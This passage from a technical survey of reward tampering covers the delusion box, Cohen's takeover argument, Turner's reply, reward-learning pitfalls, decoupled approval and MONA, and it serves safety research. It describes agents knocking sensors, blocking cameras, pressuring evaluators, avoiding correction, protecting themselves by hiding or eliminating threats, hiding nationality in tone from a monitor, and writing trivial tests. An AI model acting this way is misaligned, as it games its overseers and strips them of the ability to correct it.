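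The robot will not switch to the new function if it uses the old one to judge the consequences of switching. But the old function depends only on the counter, so if the counter is false, the function gives a high value to a world in which nobody receives any parcels.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their main example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its own utility function to 1. A realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because it would then win fewer games. But their theorem doesn't cover an agent that alters the chess program to give high rewards for lost games. They call such interference wireheading and treat it as a separate problem from self-modification.

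Schmidhuber described a similar problem in 2003. He remarks that in some uninteresting environments, a Gödel machine maximises reward by becoming dumb. For example, if the task is to repeat the same "pleasure center-activating action" forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher.

He presents this as a fact about certain tasks and does not ask whether a machine could turn an interesting task into one of them. A machine might do so under his own example of a reward axiom. Suppose a robot earns 3 units of reward whenever two input bits are both 1, which happens once every 100 steps if it does its work. It then discovers that it can set both bits to 1 every 4 steps by knocking against its sensor. Its average reward rises from 0.03 to 0.75 per step.

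If the robot uses half its steps to search for proofs, it can double its reward again, to 1.5 per step, by deleting the proof searcher. The target theorem for this rewrite would be true, and perhaps fairly easy to prove. Afterwards the robot would have no means of finding a better rewrite and no reason to look for one. The utility function would still be the one the designer wrote. The robot would never have written to the protected input variable itself, but would have used its ordinary outputs to make the environment write there.

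The proof requirement applies only to rewrites of the software. The robot's problem solver chooses ordinary actions without a proof, so it could start knocking against the sensor as soon as it had learned by trial and error that this increases its reward. The robot would need a proof only to delete the searcher.

Ring and Orseau examined the general case with their delusion box, which lets an agent control its own inputs. They considered agents that seek reward, a particular goal, correct predictions or new knowledge. The box undermined all but the knowledge-seeking agent, which presumably gains little from inputs it has written itself.

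## Tracing how reward reaches the learner through its environment

The robot that knocks against its own sensor never writes to its reward total. A reward comes at the end of a chain of causes, most of which lie outside the program, where restrictions on write access have no effect.

Suppose a robot tidies a workshop while a teacher watches through a camera. The teacher presses a button whenever the floor looks clear, and each press adds 1 to the robot's reward total.

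| Link in the chain | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Camera picture | The robot puts the tools away, so the picture shows a clear floor | The robot turns the camera towards a clear corner |
| Teacher's judgement | The robot reports correctly that it has finished | The robot claims that the tools still on the floor belong there |
| Button | The teacher presses it | The robot presses it |
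| Reward total | The program adds 1 for each press | The robot writes a larger number into the total |

A ban on writing to the total prevents only the tampering in the last row. The robot can still tamper with the camera, the teacher or the button using the arm, wheels and speaker it uses for its job.

### What the 1995 report counts as environment

In 1995, Schmidhuber suggested viewing even the work area as part of the environment of the program cells, because the system doesn't clear it between runs and the learner can leave records there for later. The learner can also leave records in the outside world, a practice the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling called "writing on the walls".

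The teacher is part of the environment, and so is also outside this boundary. A teacher can send inputs that announce a change of task, but the learner first has to discover what they mean, much as children learn to interpret the sounds their parents make. The teacher can also influence how the environment generates reward.

The learner's job is to act on its environment so that reward comes faster, and the design contains no rule that treats the teacher differently from the rest of that environment. A user may have many tasks in mind when deciding how to turn performance into reward, but Schmidhuber writes that from the learner's point of view the only task is to maximise total reward. A learner that finds an output that makes the teacher give more reward has therefore made progress on that task, though Schmidhuber does not draw this consequence for tampering.

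As Schmidhuber admits, SSA can restore the learner's old probabilities but not the earlier state of the world. If the robot's latest policy change led it to turn the camera towards the corner, the camera would still point there after SSA undid the change. The restored policy would collect rewards for a clear floor without doing anything, and its record would improve.

### The success-story test when the learner controls the reward

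Schmidhuber's guarantee that every surviving change was followed by a period of faster reward holds in any environment, including one where the learner can reach the source of its reward.

As in the earlier example, the stack holds the tags (100, 10), (200, 30) and (300, 60). This time, a change made just after time 300 leads the learner to a reward source that it controls, which gives a reward of 1 per step. By time 400, the total reward has risen from 60 to 160.

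| Measured at time 400 | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since birth | 160 | 400 | 0.4 |
| Since time 100 | 150 | 300 | 0.5 |
| Since time 200 | 130 | 200 | 0.65 |
| Since time 300 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

The rates rise from each row to the next, so SSA keeps every change and adds the tag (400, 160). The changes meet the success-story criterion of Schmidhuber and colleagues, and the tampering yields the highest rate.

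Suppose another change, just after time 400, happens to restore honest work at 0.3 per step. At time 500 the total reward is 190. The learner has earned 0.3 per step since time 400 but 130/200 = 0.65 since time 300, so SSA undoes the honest change. It then compares 0.65 since time 300 with 160/300 = 0.53 since time 200, and keeps the tampering.

A longer trial would not help, because the reward rate since 300 averages a stretch at 1.0 with a stretch at 0.3 and so always stays above 0.3. A return to honest work can pass the test only if honest work yields a higher reward rate than the tampering did.

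If the designer notices the problem and disconnects the source at time 400, but the learner keeps operating it, the total stays at 160. At time 500, the rate since 300 is 100/200 = 0.5, above the rate of 130/300 = 0.43 since 200, so the tampering change passes again. SSA does not undo it until about time 634. Until then, SSA would also undo any new change that restored honest work at 0.3 per step, because the 100 units from the tampering still count in the average that the new change must exceed.

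Subtracting those 100 units from the total would cause a different problem. The corrected total at time 400 would be 60, and SSA would undo the tampering. But the reward per step would then be only 30/200 = 0.15 since time 200, compared with 50/300 = 0.167 since time 100, so SSA would also undo the honest changes made between 200 and 300. These changes produced the learner's best honest stretch, but a hundred wasted steps lower their average. A designer who discovers tampering should therefore restore the policy, the clock and the reward total together to their state before the tampering began.

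SSA follows its own rules in all of these cases. Its arithmetic is correct, its tags are genuine, and the learner has not written to anything the designer protected.

### The delusion box

The learner in this example doesn't have to understand what it is doing. Ring and Orseau instead examined agents that understand their situation as well as any agent could. They based these agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives each one a probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run such an agent exactly, but it is useful for working out what an agent would do if it made no mistakes.

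The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a small program, d<sub>t</sub>, for the box to run. The world produces an observation o<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>, and the agent receives the version that comes out of the box:

o<sub>t</sub> = d<sub>t</sub>(o<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>)

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four agents, which differ in what they value.

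| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes, between 0 and 1 at each step | Yes, to show itself a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached a particular goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to show itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
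| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because inputs it has written itself tell it nothing new about the world |

The agent doesn't know at the start that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau work out how sure it has to be before using it. Let P be the probability it gives to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest behaviour if there is one. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, because the box pays 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if honest behaviour would earn full marks in a world without a box. The reward-seeking agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

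P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is 59 percent when honest work earns a reward of 0.3 per step, and 91 percent when it earns 0.9. A higher reward for honest work therefore delays the use of the box but doesn't prevent it, unless that reward is the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent has a much lower threshold for using the box, because in this model each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If honest success would take 12 steps and the box could display success after 5, the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2<sup>5−12</sup>, or about 0.8 percent.

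The reward-seeking agent overwrites only its reward and can still see everything else. This matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can also alter the agent's code. In a simplified version, the only possible alteration turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code intact, because only losing the use of the box can still lower its reward. Unlike Olds and Milner's rats, this agent would look after itself very carefully, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways such agents might reach safety.

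Using the box puts the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents at risk, because they have to replace their observations and so can't see danger coming. They might look for a safe place before using it.

Ring and Orseau call their results statements with supporting arguments because they do not prove all of them rigorously. Their result for the knowledge-seeking agent applies to one that already knows how its environment works, and they only expect the learning version to behave the same way. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Such an agent would at least stay interested in the real world, but that would not ensure that it did an assigned task, such as tidying a workshop. They also note that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box, which agrees with the case of the robot and its sensor.

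### Learning where the reward comes from

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent is already confident that the box exists. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain how an agent could form such a belief from ordinary rewards. A large reward is meant to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. They argue that the agent may instead conclude that the sending of the reward was itself the satisfactory thing, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

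The workshop robot, for example, has two hypotheses. The task hypothesis is that reward comes from a clear floor. The channel hypothesis is that reward comes from a press of the button. As long as the teacher presses the button exactly when the floor is clear, both fit everything the robot has observed. To find out which is right, the robot has to press the button while the floor is dirty. It then gets a reward, so the task hypothesis is false for the robot's own rewards. If no reward had come, the source might still have been further along the channel, in the wire or in a memory cell. The teacher can't correct the robot by sending a different reward, because that reward also arrives through the channel.

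The paper turns this into a prediction with the help of six assumptions. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay on the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, goes through them and discusses when each could fail:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment, so the channel hypothesis will occur to it. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent outperforming a human therapist without being as good at guessing what is causing a patient's depression.
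2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them. This might fail for an agent whose training keeps it close to human behaviour.
3. The agent doesn't start with a strong bias against the channel hypothesis. A chess program that has only ever seen chess boards probably does have one, because "the world is a chess board" is a much simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the wins. An agent that works in the real world already needs most of the longer theory for its job.
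4. A test of the two hypotheses is possible, and it costs little whichever of them is true.
5. Some way of taking over the source of reward exists. Cohen and his colleagues consider this probable whenever the agent has a rich enough choice of actions and nobody can find a theoretical argument that rules it out.
6. The agent can defeat the people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all. Weaker agents fail this condition, and Cohen makes no claim about systems that are merely at a human level.

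Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the robot earns 0.3 per step by doing its task and could earn 1 per step from the button. Testing the button takes ten steps, which earn nothing if the task hypothesis is right, so the test risks 3 units of reward. If the channel hypothesis is right, the robot gains 0.7 for every step it plans ahead, or 7,000 units over 10,000 steps. The test is then worthwhile if the probability of the channel hypothesis is above about 1 in 2,300. For a robot that looks only ten steps ahead, the possible gain is 7 units, and the probability would have to be above 30 percent. Cohen therefore regards short planning horizons as a direct way to cast doubt on the fourth assumption. He also mentions agents that have stopped learning, which cannot carry out the test.

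Cohen concludes from all six assumptions that an advanced agent planning over the long term would take over enough of the world to secure its reward, and that nobody would survive. The first five are enough to predict tampering if nobody is trying to stop the agent. The sixth matters when the evaluator notices and resists, and the step from a robot with its hand on the button to a catastrophe depends heavily on it.

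Cohen allows at most a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by developers who take no precautions of this kind will break at least one of the assumptions. All his figures are personal judgements, which he says he chose to be optimistic. The third and fourth assumptions seem the easiest to influence, because they depend on what the agent observes, how far ahead it plans and whether it is still learning, all of which a designer partly controls.

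### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Cohen and his colleagues assume an agent that chooses its actions to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) denies that training usually produces such an agent. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The workshop robot is one if it would rather press the button than tidy the floor. The essay deals with model-free policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely after they lead to reward and do not build a model of the world for planning.

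Turner's argument starts from the premise that reward during training strengthens the computations that came before it. In his example, a person rewards a robot for putting trash into a bin, which strengthens the computations the robot was just using to process trash, bins and arm movements. Later the robot learns that a button produces the rewards. Turner asks why it would press the button, since training has never strengthened a decision to pursue reward. A robot intelligent enough to understand the button would also predict that pressing it repeatedly would turn it into a robot that no longer cares about trash. That would be a loss by its current aims, so it would leave the button alone.

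Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects equally. He adds that evolution selected for the number of descendants but produced people who care about many other things.

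He also explains why theorems about reinforcement learning don't settle the matter. Some algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward, but they do so by working out the value of every state, however remote. A person following such an algorithm would cross the world to take a very rewarding drug they had never tried. Real agents don't explore everything, so the theorems don't apply to them. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but he doubts that it resembles anything real training produces. His argument therefore doesn't refute the delusion box results for the agents that Ring and Orseau described.

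Cohen answers with a task in which an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it must use the score as evidence of what counts as success in each game, form theories about what produces the score, and do whatever produces it. Cohen considers this deliberate pursuit of reward. He argues that an agent that has learned this strategy for new games would at least consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

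Turner and Cohen also disagree about why most people don't spend their lives stimulating their own reward systems. Turner tentatively suggests that people learn other values through reinforcement and then protect them. Cohen replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners, since sexual attraction, for instance, can appear before any experience that could have rewarded it. Human restraint is therefore poor evidence about a machine that learns only from reward.

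Cohen's example shows that some capable agents have to reason about where reward comes from, but not what they will do when they discover that reward no longer matches the task, which is the choice in Turner's definition. An agent could treat the score as evidence of what the designer wants and ignore it once somebody had tampered with it. Turner's selection argument also has a gap, because it relies on reward and task always occurring together in training. If the agent can reach the button during training, it can get reward without doing the task, and training then favours pressing the button.

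Turner also wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes when training begins with a pretrained language model. Such a model has already processed a great deal of text about rewards and machines that seek them, so it may produce reasoning about reward from the start, and training could strengthen that reasoning just as it strengthens reasoning about trash.

Even if Turner is right about what agents value, the source of reward may not be safe. In a footnote to Turner's essay, his colleague Quintin Pope says the trash robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values in ways it didn't endorse. Such a robot has no interest in collecting reward, but the result for the designer is similar because the teacher can no longer use the button to correct it.

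### Planning to tamper and stumbling on it

An agent can come to tamper with its reward by planning or by accident. An agent that plans has a model of its surroundings in which it can reach the source of reward. It works out that taking over the source would serve its aims, and it may do so without ever having tampered before. Ring and Orseau's agents and Cohen's agent tamper by planning, which is the possibility Turner argues against.

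A learner can stumble on tampering without modelling its effects or aiming for it. It acts partly at random, one of its actions happens to trigger a reward, and the learning procedure makes that action more likely. Turner accepts that if a robot hits the reward button while exploring early in training, training will make it more likely to hit the button again. He therefore recommends keeping the button away from the robot until it can model the effects of pressing it.

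His advice would not have worked for the 1995 learner, which never becomes able to foresee what a reward would do to its own probabilities. It also never stops learning. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* distinguishes agents with a training cut-off, which afterwards only act, from continual learners, which learn while they act. An accidental press of the button can become a habit at any age in a continual learner, whereas after a cut-off it doesn't change the policy.

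How easily this happens depends on the learning procedure. A policy-gradient method directly makes the press more likely, so one accidental press is enough to start the process. The SSA learner's probabilities change only when it executes an instruction such as IncP. A single accidental press gives a temporary advantage to whatever changes came shortly before it, most of which will have nothing to do with the button. For the tampering to last, one of the learner's random changes also has to make the press more frequent. SSA then keeps that change for as long as the extra reward continues.

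A learner can easily tamper with its reward for the first time by accident if the tampering is simple. With 19 equally likely choices, a particular instruction with three particular arguments comes up about once in 130,000 draws, and the 1995 experiments ran for a billion time steps. A particular sequence of five such instructions would come up about once in 10<sup>25</sup> draws. The learner is therefore likely to find a button within easy reach, but very unlikely to find an elaborate deception unless each step brings some reward of its own.

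A designer can thus make the learner less likely to stumble into tampering by removing the easy opportunities and watching for early signs in the reward record. Both precautions are less useful against a learner that plans, because it can combine many steps that bring no reward by themselves, and a clean record shows only that it has not yet found tampering worthwhile.

### When the separation holds

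Once the designer has protected the criterion's code and data, the separation still depends on three facts about the world outside the program.

The learner must be unable to affect the source of reward except through the work it hands in. The function learner of 1997 met this condition because it could affect the checker only by leaving a number in cell 6. For much more capable agents, Cohen proposes sealing the agent in a room with a human operator for the length of a task. The operator's movements would be tightly restricted, and tripwires would end the task if anything threatened the seal. The agent's objective must also include only rewards within that task. Otherwise it could use the operator to arrange something for after the door opens. Cohen thinks this could probably work, but he expects few developers to make the effort unless the law requires it.

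The evaluator must also have its own source of facts. In the function task, the checker needed its own copies of x, y and z. Cohen describes a reviewer who lacks such a source and has to judge an agent's conduct from its actions and observations alone. If the agent has secretly started other programs that work on its behalf and keep its observations looking normal, the reviewer can't be expected to give this conduct a low score. The agent therefore learns to produce whatever looks good to someone with only that information. In the workshop, the teacher could install a second camera out of the robot's reach, but it would not show tools that the robot had thrown into the corridor.

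Cohen argues that having the teacher approve every action in advance adds practically no safety against a dangerously advanced agent, since such an agent already had to avoid suspicious-looking actions to succeed. The argument is much less convincing for weaker learners. A robot that has learned by chance to turn the camera will not disguise the movement, and a teacher who sees the request can refuse it.

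Finally, the learner must be unable to influence the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator who knows the facts can still be influenced. The teacher may see that the floor is dirty and press the button anyway, because the robot has locked the door and opens it only after a reward. People can be bribed or frightened, unlike a program that compares two numbers, and they can also come to depend on the system they are supposed to judge.

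Giving the agent kinder goals does not necessarily solve this. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a theoretical paper, considers an agent whose goal is the welfare of a whole population, some of whose members can overrule it. The goal excludes harming the population. But if 100 people out of 10 million can overrule the agent, and its goal counts everyone equally, then manipulating all 100 reduces the population's welfare by at most one hundred-thousandth. Almost any benefit from avoiding interference would outweigh that loss. The calculation assumes that the harm stays with the 100 and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may have a reason to leave its overseers alone, since they may know something it doesn't.

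## Removing the incentive to interfere with the reward

A sealed room or a second camera makes tampering harder, but an agent that gets past it still benefits. Some designs instead change what the agent optimises, so that it gains nothing by tampering. Everitt and colleagues favour this approach because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences, including isolation and encryption of the reward process.

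### Paths from an action to a reward

*Causal influence diagrams* help researchers work out what an agent could gain from. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles are everything else that matters, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

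An agent can gain from influencing something only if the diagram has a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

Their main example is a grid with one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. At each step the agent receives

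reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants diamonds, so d should be +1 and r should be −1, but the program starts with these values swapped. The user corrects both when the agent visits the user's square. Two other squares change the values when the agent steps on them: one flips the sign of d, and the other flips the sign of r. The designer relies on the agent to visit the user and avoid those two squares.

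Suppose all three objects fit into the goal area. The agent could earn 2 per step by collecting the two rocks, or visit the user and earn 1 by collecting the diamond. It does best by flipping d, so that both values are +1, and collecting all three objects to earn 3. This result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 by the designer's standard. In the diagram, the path behind this behaviour runs from the agent's action to the next reward function, and then to the next reward.

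### Planning by the current reward function

The remedy, as in the Gödel machine, is to let the agent score its predicted future with the reward function it has now. Let S<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at step t, and Θ<sub>t</sub> the reward function in force at that step. At step k, the two kinds of agent maximise different sums over the steps to come:

- Ordinary agent: Σ<sub>t</sub> R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>)
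- Agent that plans by the current reward function: Σ<sub>t</sub> R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>)

Later reward functions don't appear in the second sum, so the agent can't raise its score by changing them to give higher rewards. But they still determine the agent's later actions, which affect the score. How the agent responds to correction depends on whether it takes this effect into account.

An agent that takes into account how changing its reward function would affect its later behavior is essentially the realistic agent of 2016. In the grid, it judges every option by its initial, faulty function, which gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Leaving the function alone is worth 2, while setting both values to +1 is worth only 2 − 1 = 1, because its future self would also bring in the diamond. Visiting the user is worth −1. The agent therefore avoids the user and collects rocks.

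An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function plans as if it would keep collecting rocks whatever those changes were. It therefore has no reason to step on the two squares or to avoid the user, who stands in its way. When it walks past, the user corrects its reward function, and the agent then plans by the corrected version.

| Agent | What it does in the grid | Reward it receives per step | Worth to the designer per step |
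|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Plans by the current function and takes later changes into account | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Plans by the current function and ignores later changes | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The good result in the last row depends partly on the layout, because this agent neither avoids nor seeks correction. If the user stood a few squares off its route, the agent would presumably walk by and collect rocks until the user came to it. It also can't prepare for a correction that it could easily foresee, so it may push rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds.

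An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function also won't protect it from an accidental overwrite, whereas an agent that takes those changes into account will. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the designer, who must decide whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's freedom to make changes. A designer may also make this choice unknowingly when choosing a learning algorithm. Some versions of SARSA, a standard method that learns from what the agent actually does next, may naturally take later changes into account. Q-learning, which learns from the best action the agent could take next, may naturally ignore them.

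For both kinds of agent, the reward function must depend only on the state of the world and affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read an agent's reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate, as the parcel robot did to get another company's help. For the agent that takes later changes into account, the reward function must also contain no information about how the world behaves. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

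### Rewarding beliefs instead of inputs

An agent can still feed false inputs to a reward function it leaves unchanged. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds in that view. The agent can add fake diamonds, which work like pictures taped to its camera lens, and then go and look at the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that plans with a model has to track which diamonds are real so that it can predict what it will see once the pictures are gone. Taping on a picture changes what the camera shows but doesn't make the agent believe there is another diamond.

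The reward function then has to read those beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores 90 percent confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order to (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. The method also requires that the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth. If nothing the agent could see depends on whether the diamond is real, training does not push its model to keep track of that.

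### Learning the reward from people

Designers often can't write down the reward function, so they let the agent learn it from people while it works. The agent may then steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have, *unriggability* and *uninfluenceability*.

A reward-learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. As an example of a riggable process, suppose a workshop robot must ask whether its owner wants the screws sorted, for a reward of 10, or an old clock repaired, for a reward of 4. The owner is equally likely to want either, so asking without interfering yields 7 on average. The robot could instead hide the clock first, which takes time and reduces its reward by 2, but ensures that the owner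 says "screws". This yields 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot hides the clock.

The robot loses 2 units by hiding the clock, whichever task is the right one, so a robot that knew its task would never hide it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that an agent may do this, accepting a sure loss under every possible reward function to push its learning in a convenient direction.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose the owner wants the screws sorted on days when they are badly mixed and the clock repaired on days when it is badly broken, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. The owner then always wants the harder task, which is worth 4, while the other is worth 10. A robot that records the opposite of the owner's answer every day earns 10 a day. It still records "screws" on half the days, so the average hasn't changed, but it does the wrong job every day.

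An uninfluenceable process prevents this too, because it treats the reward function as a fact about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. If the fact is what the owner wanted before the conversation began, a swapped record is no evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process:

- Direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it never sees, and treats whatever people tell it as evidence. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user is trustworthy.
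- Counterfactual learning. The agent works out which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. In the grid, it predicts that the user would have corrected it, so it can collect the diamond straight away.

Agents of both kinds can plan for several possible corrections at once, which may make them more careful about side effects. But the designer has to specify a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the process consists of asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent". The direct learner also needs a rule for how people's statements relate to what they want, and it can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes the intended reward.

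These agents may also ignore real corrections. A direct learner with a bad rule can dismiss a correction as uninformative. A counterfactual learner can ignore a correction that people make only because of what it did. Suppose it breaks a window, and the owner adds a penalty for broken windows. Under the safe policy, the window would not have broken and the owner would not have added the penalty, so the agent may carry on as before. Since both kinds of agent gain from information, they may also get it by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user. Clark likewise says that uncertain agents defer only if their uncertainty is well calibrated and the people overruling them are rational.

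Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore future changes to the learning process. It would then have no reason to stop the user from switching the learning off and leaving it with the reward function it has at that point.

### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) change how the agent collects feedback and leave its beliefs alone. Normally the agent acts, and a person rates that action. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions separately from its policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other.

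Suppose the agent has two actions, work and tamper. An honest evaluator rates work at 0.6 and tampering at 0, but tampering raises every rating to 1. The agent chooses each action half the time. With ordinary feedback, work gets an average of 0.6 and tampering gets 1, so training makes tampering more common.

With decoupled feedback, the agent carries out the tampering half the time, whatever it asks about. Questions about work then get an average rating of ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 1 = 0.8, and questions about tampering get ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. The corrupted ratings raise the two averages by different amounts, but work still averages higher, so training now makes work more common.

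If the agent tampers with probability p, the gap between the two averages is 0.6 × (1 − p). Work therefore has the higher average whenever p is below 1, but the gap approaches zero as p approaches 1, so a designer should start with a policy that rarely tampers.

The calculation assumes that tampering corrupts all ratings alike. If the agent can make the evaluator rate tampering at 1 and everything else at 0, questions about work average 0.3 and questions about tampering average 0.5, so the design no longer removes the incentive to tamper. People must also rate actions they never see carried out, based on the consequences they foresee.

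Uesato and colleagues compared their method with a tampering detector, a neural network whose output lowers the agent's reward. They trained the detector on examples labelled as tampering or not. Decoupling has the advantage that nobody needs to have recognised the tampering beforehand.

### Short horizons and far-sighted approval

The most thoroughly tested of these designs comes from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a workshop robot might cover the camera and then leave the tools on the floor. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the first step because it leads to reward later.

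MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns each action from the reward for that action alone, which has two parts:

r<sub>MONA</sub> = r<sup>I</sup> + r<sup>A</sup>

Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward from the task, and r<sup>A</sup> is the approval, an evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. All long-term planning has to come from the evaluator. When the robot covers the camera, it gets whatever the evaluator thinks covering a camera is worth, and later rewards don't count towards that action. The evaluator only has to see no particular benefit in the action, even if it doesn't recognise it as the start of a hack.

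Farquhar and colleagues confirm this with a causal influence diagram. An ordinary agent may gain from influencing all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent may gain only from influencing the present state, reward and approval. Because it may still gain from influencing approval, the MONA agent may learn to make a single action look better than it is.

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of these involve training a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks.

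In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code that has to pass them. It gets a small reward for tests that are valid and correct, even if they are narrow. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. The MONA agent received less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Each method had ten training runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They acknowledge that this probably affected training in subtle ways.

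In the loan task, the model summarises an application without mentioning nationality and then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predict it 70 percent of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the highest average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent reached roughly that score, and the ordinary agent exceeded it.

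A monitor found almost no mention of nationality in either agent's summaries, but the ordinary agent had learned to convey it through tone. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not. In one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it, so it probably did not learn to hide nationality because of the monitor's penalty.

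The third setting, Camera Dropbox, involves direct interference with a sensor. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should earn only 1. But it can push one box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of cases and did the intended task in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent hacked the reward in 0 percent of cases and did the intended task in 99.9 percent. Farquhar and colleagues also began training with an agent that always hacked, and it unlearned the habit under MONA. Because this agent already knew how to hack, its improvement can't be explained by a failure to discover the hack.

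### Where the approval comes from

The protection depends on the evaluator not looking at outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the evaluator's judgement in the loan task with an apparently objective measure. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result served as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision, and it began using nationality again.

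They rank the options by how closely approval depends on outcomes. The safest evaluator approves an action only if it would help the evaluator finish the task themselves, but this severely limits what the agent can learn. They generally prefer an evaluator who predicts how useful the action will be to the agent. A prediction market would draw on more knowledge, but its traders might notice the hidden code and bet on the agent's success without telling anyone. Approval depends most on outcomes when the evaluator waits for the real result and rewards the agent accordingly, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

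As a step towards practical use, Heath replaced the perfect evaluator in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. One simple model estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time.

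This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at everything has few chances to hack. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations were run only once. Heath acknowledges all of this and thinks longer training might bring the hacking back.

Even with good approval, MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer therefore has to keep steps small enough for the evaluator to judge. Farquhar and colleagues also offer no guarantee against longer hacks, because an agent may set one up by accident if the first step looks good for other reasons. A language model may also pursue a hack because of tendencies it acquired elsewhere in its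 training.

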